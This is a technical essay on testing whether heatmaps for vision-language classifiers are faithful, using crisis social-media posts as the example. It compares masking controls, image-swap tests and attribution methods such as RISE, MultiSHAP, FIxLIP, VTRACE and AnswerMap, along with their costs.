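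Photos contain a lot of repetition, so a classifier can lose much of an image without harm. When Lan and colleagues randomly discarded 75% of the image tokens, two of their models lost only about 3% in accuracy. Judging whether a given drop in accuracy is large therefore requires a random control.

The control mask should match the highlighted region in shape as well as area. Highlighted patches often form a block that covers a whole object, while scattered random patches leave part of every object visible, which makes them too weak a control. Scattered masks can also be too disruptive, because random removal can add a confusing pattern, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. Moving the highlighted block to other places in the photo avoids both problems. Averaging over many positions is more reliable than using one.

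One test is to change the text while keeping the photo the same. Suppose a photo shows a roofless house and a fallen tree. The heatmap highlights the house when the text is "roofs gone everywhere" and the tree when it is "trees down on our street", and both texts support the label "infrastructure damage". Suppose also that, with either text, hiding the house lowers the label's probability by 0.15 and hiding the tree lowers it by 0.05. Then the heatmap has changed with the text even though the classifier's use of the photo has stayed the same.

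Changing the text may change how a classifier uses the photo, as with the skunk meme. In that case, the heatmap should change too, and masking should confirm that the classifier uses the photo differently.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) shows a good way to run an image-swap test. The study kept a yes-or-no question about a medical finding fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's, for which the correct answer was either the same or reversed. The table shows how often three models changed a correct answer after the swap.

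| Model | New X-ray, same correct answer | New X-ray, opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

Gemma's answers depended on the finding in the X-ray, but almost half of its correct answers stayed the same when they should have reversed. Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not the finding changed, so they hardly depended on it. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Testing only with opposite X-rays would have made Mistral appear to use the evidence a little, when its answers were mostly responding to any change in the image.

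Accuracy would not have shown this, because a language model that never saw an X-ray scored 55.3% across all the questions, higher than Mistral (46.6%) or LLaVA-Med (47.9%).

For a crisis post, the photo would be replaced with one that has the same label, and then with one that has a different label. If neither replacement changes the probability, the classifier isn't using the photo, and any bright patch in the heatmap is misleading. Lan and colleagues made a smaller change, editing the named object into something else. Six models still classified the original object as present in 27% to 63% of cases. In a crisis photo, such an edit could turn a collapsed wall into an intact one without changing the rest of the photo.

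**Absent object.** On a photo of a flooded street, the heatmap for a word such as "giraffe" should be dark. With a dual encoder, one can add the word to the score table without changing the classifier's input or prediction, so any bright area comes from the heatmap method. ViLT processes the word and the image patches together, so the word's heatmap needs a separate forward pass. The test should also include words such as "killed", which are more likely than "giraffe" to appear in real rationales.

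Reporting results separately for posts whose text and photo agree and posts where they diverge can reveal the failures that matter most, which an average can hide. Suppose that hiding the highlighted patches lowers the probability by 0.20 in the 90% of posts where text and photo agree, but by only 0.02 in the other 10%, while hiding random patches lowers it by 0.05 in both groups. The average drop is 0.182 for the highlighted patches and 0.05 for random ones, even though the highlighted patches do worse than random on the posts where text and photo diverge.

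VLTCrisis's published scores can't be split this way because its test set contains only pairs in which the text and image have the same label. The version of CrisisMMD with different labels for text and image could supply the missing posts. The probability test would work on them because it doesn't need a true label.

### Recent masking results

A heatmap that depends on words can pass a test with a random control. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) built a vision-language model that breaks a question into smaller ones and searches the image for evidence on each. They tested it on V* Bench, a set of questions about fine details and positions in photos, and masked the regions that received the most attention.

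| Mask | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 83.8 |
| Same number of random regions | 77.7 |
| Regions with the most attention | 36.5 |

On V* Bench, masking the attended regions lowered the score by 47.3 points, compared with 6.1 for random regions. This is strong evidence that the attention map located the parts of the image the model's answers depended on. The benchmark suits this test because the answer often lies in a small part of the photo. Evidence of storm damage may fill the whole photo, so even a perfect heatmap might not produce as large a gap between the two kinds of masking.

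The map also differs from a transferred heatmap because it comes from the attention the model uses to retrieve image evidence for each smaller question. Masking the attended regions therefore removes evidence the model would have used. A transferred heatmap relies on similarity between words and patches, which a classifier may not use to make its prediction. The result shows that word-dependent maps can be faithful, but each method still needs its own test.

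In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an answer is more trustworthy when the model's attention is concentrated in one place. Across 3,090 answers from LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, the number of separate attention clusters on the image was almost uncorrelated with correctness (0.001), as was a measure of how widely the attention was spread (−0.012). Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma.

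Both findings can be true. The correlation measures whether the model is right more often when its attention is concentrated, while masking measures how its accuracy on the same questions changes when the attended patches are hidden. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with concentrated attention and 100 with scattered attention, and gets 70 right in each group, so the correlation is zero. If masking then lowers both groups to 60, the attended patches helped in both.

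Mann and colleagues found that in about 15% of the LLaVA-1.5 failures they examined, attention was tightly focused on the right object. For example, the model might attend only to a chair and still answer that there was no chair. In about 22% of its correct answers, attention was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. A model can attend to the right patches but misinterpret them, and scattered attention is appropriate for some questions.

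Attention does carry some information about whether an answer is correct. A classifier trained on LLaVA-1.5's attention maps from all 32 layers separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance. One trained on the model's internal state at a single layer reached 0.956. A person looking at one heatmap has much less information than either classifier, so a tidy bright area on a collapsed roof does not indicate that the label is right.

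The masking results are less certain because Mann and colleagues report no control with random masks. LLaVA-1.5 was one of the two models that lost only about 3% when Lan and colleagues discarded 75% of the image tokens, which suggests that random masks would have had little effect on it. But discarding tokens after the image encoder differs from masking patches, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches and the remaining tokens may still describe the discarded ones.

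### Are masked photos a fair test?

A photo with black squares is unlike anything in a classifier's training data, so the prediction may change because of the squares themselves rather than the loss of the evidence they cover.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out parts of an image can itself distort a classifier's predictions. When they did this to ImageNet photos, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, began to predict classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". It often changed its answer even when they removed the least relevant parts first. They then compared four sets of LIME explanations, one of them random, by masking the regions each ranked highest. Masking changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate for all four sets.

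Comparing the heatmap's mask with a random mask of the same size partly controls for how unnatural masked photos look. Both masks make the photo about equally unnatural, so any difference in the classifier's response should reflect the evidence they hide. But ResNet-50 reacted so strongly to the black squares that there was no measurable difference.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed training a new model on the masked photos so that the masks are no longer unfamiliar, a method called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, the original ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a retrained model reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

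The retrained model differs from the original, though, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. It can learn to use evidence that the original didn't use. With crisis posts, it could also learn to rely more on the text. So even if hiding the rubble didn't reduce the retrained model's accuracy, the original classifier might still have depended on it.

Masks can also reveal the label through their shape, much as patterns of asterisks can. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), a later method called ROAD demonstrated this leak and replaced retraining with filling in the missing pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that a map with less information about the model can get a better ROAR score, and finds that blurring maps often improves their scores. This matters particularly for transferred heatmaps, because a coarse map based on words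 could score better without telling us anything about the classifier.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes blurring and inpainting (filling a gap with plausible content) as good ways to remove information from an image, though it says researchers have not agreed on a best method. A blurred photo looks more natural than one with black squares, but a blurred flood may still be recognisable as a brown surface between houses.

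The choice of fill can reverse a result. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested heatmaps for classifiers that detect defects on silicon wafers. When they replaced the highlighted pixels with zeros, the heatmaps for a vision transformer scored well above those for three other models. When they blurred those pixels instead, the order reversed. They conclude that a faithfulness score describes a combination of model, heatmap method and fill, so it shouldn't be reported for the heatmap method alone.

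Transformers offer a cleaner solution because they process an image as a set of patches, any of which can be left out. When Jain and colleagues dropped patches from a vision transformer's input, it usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class, and retraining made little difference. In the LIME comparison, the transformer's own explanations now did better than the random ones.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, similarly removed patches in order of importance from the input to a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where lower is better. In one version they blacked out the patches, and in the other they blocked all attention to them.

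| Order of removal | Blacked out | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

The two best heatmap methods were barely distinguishable from random when tested with black patches, but far better than random when tested by blocking attention. Someone using only black patches might have rejected two useful methods. The study covers one model with a low accuracy of 57%, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

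ViLT is a transformer too, and it already accepts photos with different numbers of patches, so leaving some out should disturb it less than blacking them out. The patches have to be removed before the first layer so that their information can't reach the words or the other patches.

**Correcting the output.** *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts its scores for masked inputs with a simple formula:

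corrected scores = W × raw scores + b

The table W and the list b are fitted so that the corrected prediction for a masked photo matches the original prediction for the full photo. VLTCrisis has five classes, so this requires fitting only 30 numbers. The correction could remove a general tilt towards one class, such as "not humanitarian" for heavily masked posts. But it is fitted to recover the original label even when the mask has removed the evidence for that label, so it might also hide some genuine effects of masking.

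Replacing the image with another real photo avoids the need for masks, but the replacement should be the kind of image the classifier normally receives. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with a photo of a cat, Gemma-4-26B mostly replied that there was no chest to examine. This shows that the model detected the change, but not how it uses X-rays. For crisis posts, the replacement should be another disaster photo.

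Testing VLTCrisis requires particular care because its second ViLT was trained on photos with the low-scoring patches blurred, so a photo with only its best-matching patches blurred is unlike its training data. Training the second ViLT on randomly blurred photos would cover both cases, but it would also change the model being tested. Without retraining, one could run the patch test twice, once with blurring and once with attention blocked. If the highlighted patches matter more than the control patches both times, unnatural inputs are unlikely to explain the difference.

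## Measuring image evidence without going through the text

Hiding patches can expose a misleading heatmap. Repeated many times, it can also produce a heatmap, without anyone choosing words or scoring matches.

### Random masking

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random parts of a photo thousands of times and record the classifier's output each time. RISE is the method behind the RNET heatmaps that Nguyen and colleagues compared with their own. The importance of patch j is:

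importance of j = average probability of the label over the masks that leave j visible

Petsiuk and colleagues write this average as a weighted sum of masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that the two are equal if every mask either keeps or hides each pixel completely.

One example is the post "The storm wrecked so many homes here", with a photo of intact houses and a heap of rubble. If the text stays visible and the photo has only three parts, there are eight possible masks. The probabilities in this example are invented.

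| Visible parts of the photo | Probability of "infrastructure damage" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Sky | 0.69 |
| Houses | 0.70 |
| Houses and sky | 0.70 |
| Rubble | 0.89 |
| Rubble and sky | 0.89 |
| Rubble and houses | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.90 |

The four masks that leave the rubble visible average 0.895, compared with 0.80 for the houses and 0.795 for the sky. The map is therefore brightest on the rubble, whereas the heatmap transferred from "wrecked so many homes" was dark there.

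All three numbers are high because the text alone gives 0.69. Subtracting the average over the masks that hide each part leaves 0.20 for the rubble, 0.01 for the houses and 0 for the sky. The order is the same, but the differences measure each part's effect. If the photo had no influence, all three would be close to zero and the map would stay dark unless someone rescaled it.

A real photo has too many possible masks to try them all, so RISE uses a random sample. In the example, the outputs vary by about 0.10 around their mean, so a difference estimated from N random masks has a typical error of roughly 2 × 0.10 / √N. That error is 0.02 with 100 masks, twice the true effect of the houses, and 0.003 with 4,000. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per photo for one network and 8,000 for another, and some of their maps still contain background noise.

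To make a mask, they switch each cell of a 7 × 7 grid on or off at random, enlarge the grid smoothly and shift it by a random distance. The smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges, which can themselves affect the classifier's output. For example, they warn that an oval piece of a photo on a plain background might look like a balloon to a classifier.

On ImageNet photos classified by ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 (lower is better) and an insertion score of 0.727 (higher is better). LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and the gradient method Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677. These tests suit RISE because it also builds its maps by masking.

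Results on CLIP were less consistent. Bourigault, Bourigault and Mandic (2024), in *Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution with Cross-Attention Guidance*, kept the parts of an image that each method ranked highest and measured how much the image's match with the text fell. For captioned web images, the fall was 1.09 with RISE and 1.01 with the best method. For chest X-rays, RISE was the worst of seven methods even though it runs the model thousands of times, with a fall of 3.85 compared with 0.46 for the best.

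### What a word and a patch do together

RISE gives each patch one number for a fixed text, so it can't show that a skunk makes a meme insulting only because of the words beside it. An interaction value can. It is the effect of a word and a patch together, minus the effect of each alone:

interaction = score(both) − score(patch only) − score(word only) + score(neither)

The invented scores below are probabilities of the predicted label, with the rest of the post unchanged.

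| Visible | "Smell" and the skunk | "Roofs" and a roofless house | "Safe" and burnt-out cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Word only | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Patch only | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Interaction | 0.75 | −0.55 | 0 |

The skunk meme is synergistic because the word and the patch have far more effect together than separately. The roofless house is suppressive because the word and the patch support the same label, so once one is visible the other adds little. Conflicting evidence can also produce a negative value, so distinguishing repetition from contradiction requires checking the patch's effect on its own as well as the sign.

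A more serious limit is that a map made only of interactions would leave the cars dark, as a transferred heatmap might. The cars decide the label, but their interaction with "safe" is zero because their effect is the same with or without the word.

The measured interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose two unrelated pieces of evidence each add 2 to the log-odds of a label whose probability starts at 0.50. Either one alone raises the probability to 0.88, and both together raise it to 0.98. The interaction is −0.28 in probability but zero in log-odds, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Log-odds are therefore the better choice for a classifier, and *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them for its own.

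### MultiSHAP

An interaction also depends on what else is visible. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) averages it over random selections of the other words and patches. For each selection, it computes the four scores for every word-patch pair that the selection leaves out. It sets hidden patches to zero and replaces hidden words with a mask symbol. The resulting table has the same rows and columns as a score table, but its entries come from the model's output and can be negative.

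Wang and Wang applied it to ViLT and a medical model, which answered questions about images, and to CLIP, which matched photos with captions. They used 500 examples from each of four datasets. When they gave CLIP the false caption "A baby holding a watermelon in his left hand", the word "watermelon" had strongly negative interactions with the banana the baby was actually holding. These interactions could easily have been positive, since both are fruit.

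In one failure case, the model was asked "What color is the top of the bottle in the fridge?" The cap was white, but the model answered "orange". MultiSHAP showed strong positive interactions with colourful objects lower in the fridge. Wang and Wang conclude that background words and unrelated patches drove the model's high confidence. A heatmap transferred from "bottle" would probably have highlighted the bottle and hidden the problem.

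This reading needs checking because Wang and Wang say they explain the predicted answer's score, but define it as the correct answer's. If they used the score for the correct answer, "white", the positive interactions would support "white" and could not explain why the model answered "orange". Covering the colourful objects and asking the model the same question again would have tested the reading directly.

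They report no deletion or insertion scores. Their summary measure, the positive share of total interaction strength, averaged between 0.515 and 0.558 on the four datasets. Noise with equal amounts above and below zero would give 0.5, so these averages are weak evidence that the tables are accurate.

Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, built a stricter test and applied it to MultiSHAP and other methods. They trained two models with the same architecture on questions such as how many red squares are left of a blue circle. One model had to use the positions, while the other could succeed by counting all the red squares, because its training pictures had none anywhere else. A faithful method should explain the two models differently, but Belsare and colleagues found that widely used methods failed to tell them apart.

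On a laptop, MultiSHAP took 70 seconds per example with 128 random selections and 17.5 seconds with 32. Each photo had 49 patches. ViLT's largest grid has 240, so the same text would produce about five times as many pairs.

### The weighted Banzhaf method

MultiSHAP's Shapley weighting gives every number of visible items the same total weight, so nearly blank inputs count as much as nearly complete ones. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, make this adjustable. Their method, FIxLIP, keeps each word and patch visible with probability p, then fits a simple formula to the model's similarity scores:

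predicted score = constant + values of the visible items + values of the visible pairs

With p = 0.7, most of the input stays visible, so the masked examples look more natural. The item values measure the effect of each word or patch alone, and the pair values measure interactions. Baniecki and colleagues draw one heatmap by adding p times the sum of a patch's pair values to the patch's own value. If applied to a classifier, this formula could credit the burnt-out cars for their contribution.

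Each explanation used about 2.1 million masked image-text combinations. This is feasible for CLIP because it encodes image and text separately, so a thousand masked images and a thousand masked texts give a million combinations from only 2,000 encodings. ViLT would have to process each combination separately. Reusing CLIP's encodings sped up the model runs by a factor of more than 20 and the whole procedure by a factor of about five.

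Baniecki and colleagues tested CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP-2. In one test, they joined four photos into one picture, named one to four of the objects in the text, and measured what share of the interaction strength had the correct sign, where chance is 0.25. The results are for CLIP.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values for single items | 0.70 | 0.37 |
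| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Grad-ECLIP and the single-item Shapley values fell towards chance because one map for the whole text can't separate "banana" from "cat". XCLIP, which computes only word-patch pairs, did best with four objects. But it did worse than FIxLIP on insertion and deletion, so linking words to the right objects is not enough to explain a score. Baniecki and colleagues think XCLIP did worse because it omits the effects of single items.

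In another example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch showing the printed word "dollar", which a person looking for a doll would not have guessed.

The insertion and deletion results for CLIP come from 1,000 captioned photos to which the model gave its highest similarity scores. The text and image agree in these pairs, so the results provide little evidence about posts in which they diverge.

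### Ranking words and patches together

A reader may also want to know whether the photo or the text mattered more. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, found that methods designed for text can rank the visual evidence too low when they put words and image patches in one list. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs, but two earlier methods put no image patch among the ten most important items. Answer letters, punctuation and words from the question filled much of the list.

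Their method, VTRACE, rescales the patches. It hides the whole image, then the whole text, then both, and measures each time how far the log-probability of the model's response falls:

image effect = ½ × (fall without image + fall without both − fall without text)

The text effect is calculated the same way, with "image" and "text" swapped. If the falls are 2 without the image, 3 without the text and 7 without both, the image effect is 3 and the text effect is 4. Suppose the raw scores add up to 1 for the patches and 9 for the words. VTRACE then multiplies every patch score by 6.75, so that the patch and word totals have the same 3 to 4 ratio as the effects. After this scaling, seven of the top ten items in the dog example were patches.

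VTRACE also adds up a patch's indirect influence on the response through words the model generated earlier. In one photo, the patch showing a police officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct influence and 2nd by direct and indirect influence combined.

On six visual reasoning benchmarks, VTRACE's insertion score for the joint ranking was 7.1% better than the best earlier results, and its deletion score was 18.0% better. Most of the benefit came from the indirect routes.

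| Version of VTRACE | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without rescaling | 0.602 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect routes | 0.470 | 0.273 |

Rescaling multiplies every patch's score by the same number, so it cannot change which patch is brightest in the heatmap. It helps only when a reader compares patches with words.

### Querying strips of the image

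*AnswerMap* (2026) needs far fewer runs than RISE. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model one strip at a time, and asks whether the target is there. Each square's score is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for covering one square at a time.

The multiplication can create false matches. If one wrecked car is at the top left and another at the bottom right, both rows and both columns get a high probability, so the two empty corners where they cross do too.

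To test the maps, the researchers turned the top-ranked eighth of each image gray. The table shows how often a correct answer from Qwen3-VL-4B changed. TextVQA questions are about writing in photos, and GQA questions are about objects and how they relate.

| Method that chose the region | TextVQA (%) | GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Covering one square at a time | 48.8 | 18.2 |
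| Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Random | 8.2 | 4.5 |

On three other models, AnswerMap led the square-by-square method by less than one percentage point on TextVQA. Its main advantage is the lower cost.

Covering a square tests whether the model needs it, given the rest of the photo, whereas showing a strip alone tests whether its content is enough for the model to recognise something. In a street full of rubble, the model may not need any single square, but this repetition doesn't hide the evidence in a strip shown alone. However, strips can miss evidence that depends on distant parts of the photo.

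AnswerMap is also fairly good at detecting when a model reports an object that isn't in the photo. When Qwen3-VL-4B answered that a photo contained an object, the map's highest value distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.833. The method needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the researchers could also run it on GPT-6 Sol through its public interface.

### What changes for a classifier

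VTRACE and AnswerMap are for models that generate answers. RISE and MultiSHAP need only a label's score. FIxLIP explains a similarity score, but the same formula could be fitted to a label's log-odds.

VTRACE's rescaling would also work with a label's log-odds. Its calculation of indirect routes is harder to transfer because it assumes that each token draws only on earlier ones, while in ViLT every token and patch draws on all the others. A classifier also generates no intermediate words to trace.

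A classifier with five fixed labels can't answer AnswerMap's yes-or-no question. Instead, one could pair each strip with the post's text and measure how much the strip raises the log-odds of "infrastructure damage" compared with a blank photo. But a classifier trained on whole photos may handle thin strips badly. Even for Qwen3-VL-4B, a measure of agreement between the map and the model's own pointing fell from 1.46 with six strips in each direction to 0.22 with 40.

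In VLTCrisis, masking only the second ViLT's input keeps the chosen words fixed, but it can miss the burnt-out cars if the first stage has already blurred them. Masking the original photo would measure a patch's total effect, including its effect on the choice of words.

Hasić and colleagues designed their method for classifiers of image-text pairs. It generates edits of the image and text that change the predicted label, rather than using blank squares. It then restores the original image, the original text or both to measure the effect of each and of their interaction. In one example, a classifier diagnosed a collapsed lung although the report ruled it out. The image accounted for 86.8% of the total effect, and removing a tube-related feature changed the diagnosis.

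They also trained classifiers to exploit small planted marks. The edits located the marks well, with an overlap of 0.97 on pictures of digits and 0.84 on chest X-rays, where 1 is perfect. Using generated edits avoids much of the problem with unnatural masked photos, but the result depends on which edits the generators find. For crisis posts, someone would first have to train generators on similar photos and texts.

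### Cost and coverage

| Method | Model runs per post | Words it needs | Evidence the text omits | Dependence on masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, as in VLTCrisis | 2 | Marked words for training | Usually missed | None for the alignment scores |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | None | Can be shown | High |
| MultiSHAP | Tens of thousands | None marked | Missed if no word changes its effect | High |
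| FIxLIP | About 2.1 million combinations | None marked | Can be shown | High, but adjustable |
| VTRACE | About 4 | None marked | Can be shown | Only in the rescaling |
| AnswerMap | 16 for an 8 × 8 map | A question | Shown if the question covers it | Depends on cropping instead |

For Nguyen and colleagues' 955 test posts, RISE with 8,000 masks would take 7.64 million runs, AnswerMap 15,280 and VLTCrisis 1,910. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) trains a second network, Seq2SHAP, to predict Shapley values, so new examples no longer need thousands of masked runs. But the map is then the second network's prediction and needs its own test.

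Transfer is still reasonable when the goal is to help a reader find what the text mentions, such as the collapsed bridge in a crowded photo. It also suits large volumes of posts whose text and photo usually agree, if masking tests on a sample show that the highlighted patches affect the label. RISE is safer for a post that has little useful text or a photo that contradicts the text, although it takes more computation.

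A relief agency could combine the two methods by making a transferred heatmap for every post, then running the classifier twice more, once with the bright patches hidden and once with an equal area elsewhere hidden. If hiding the bright patches had no more effect than hiding the other area, it could run RISE on that post. With 4,000 masks per post and one post in ten failing this test, the 955 posts would need about 384,000 RISE runs instead of 3.8 million. The agency should also run RISE on a random sample of the posts that pass, because the bright patches can matter even when patches with stronger evidence are dark.
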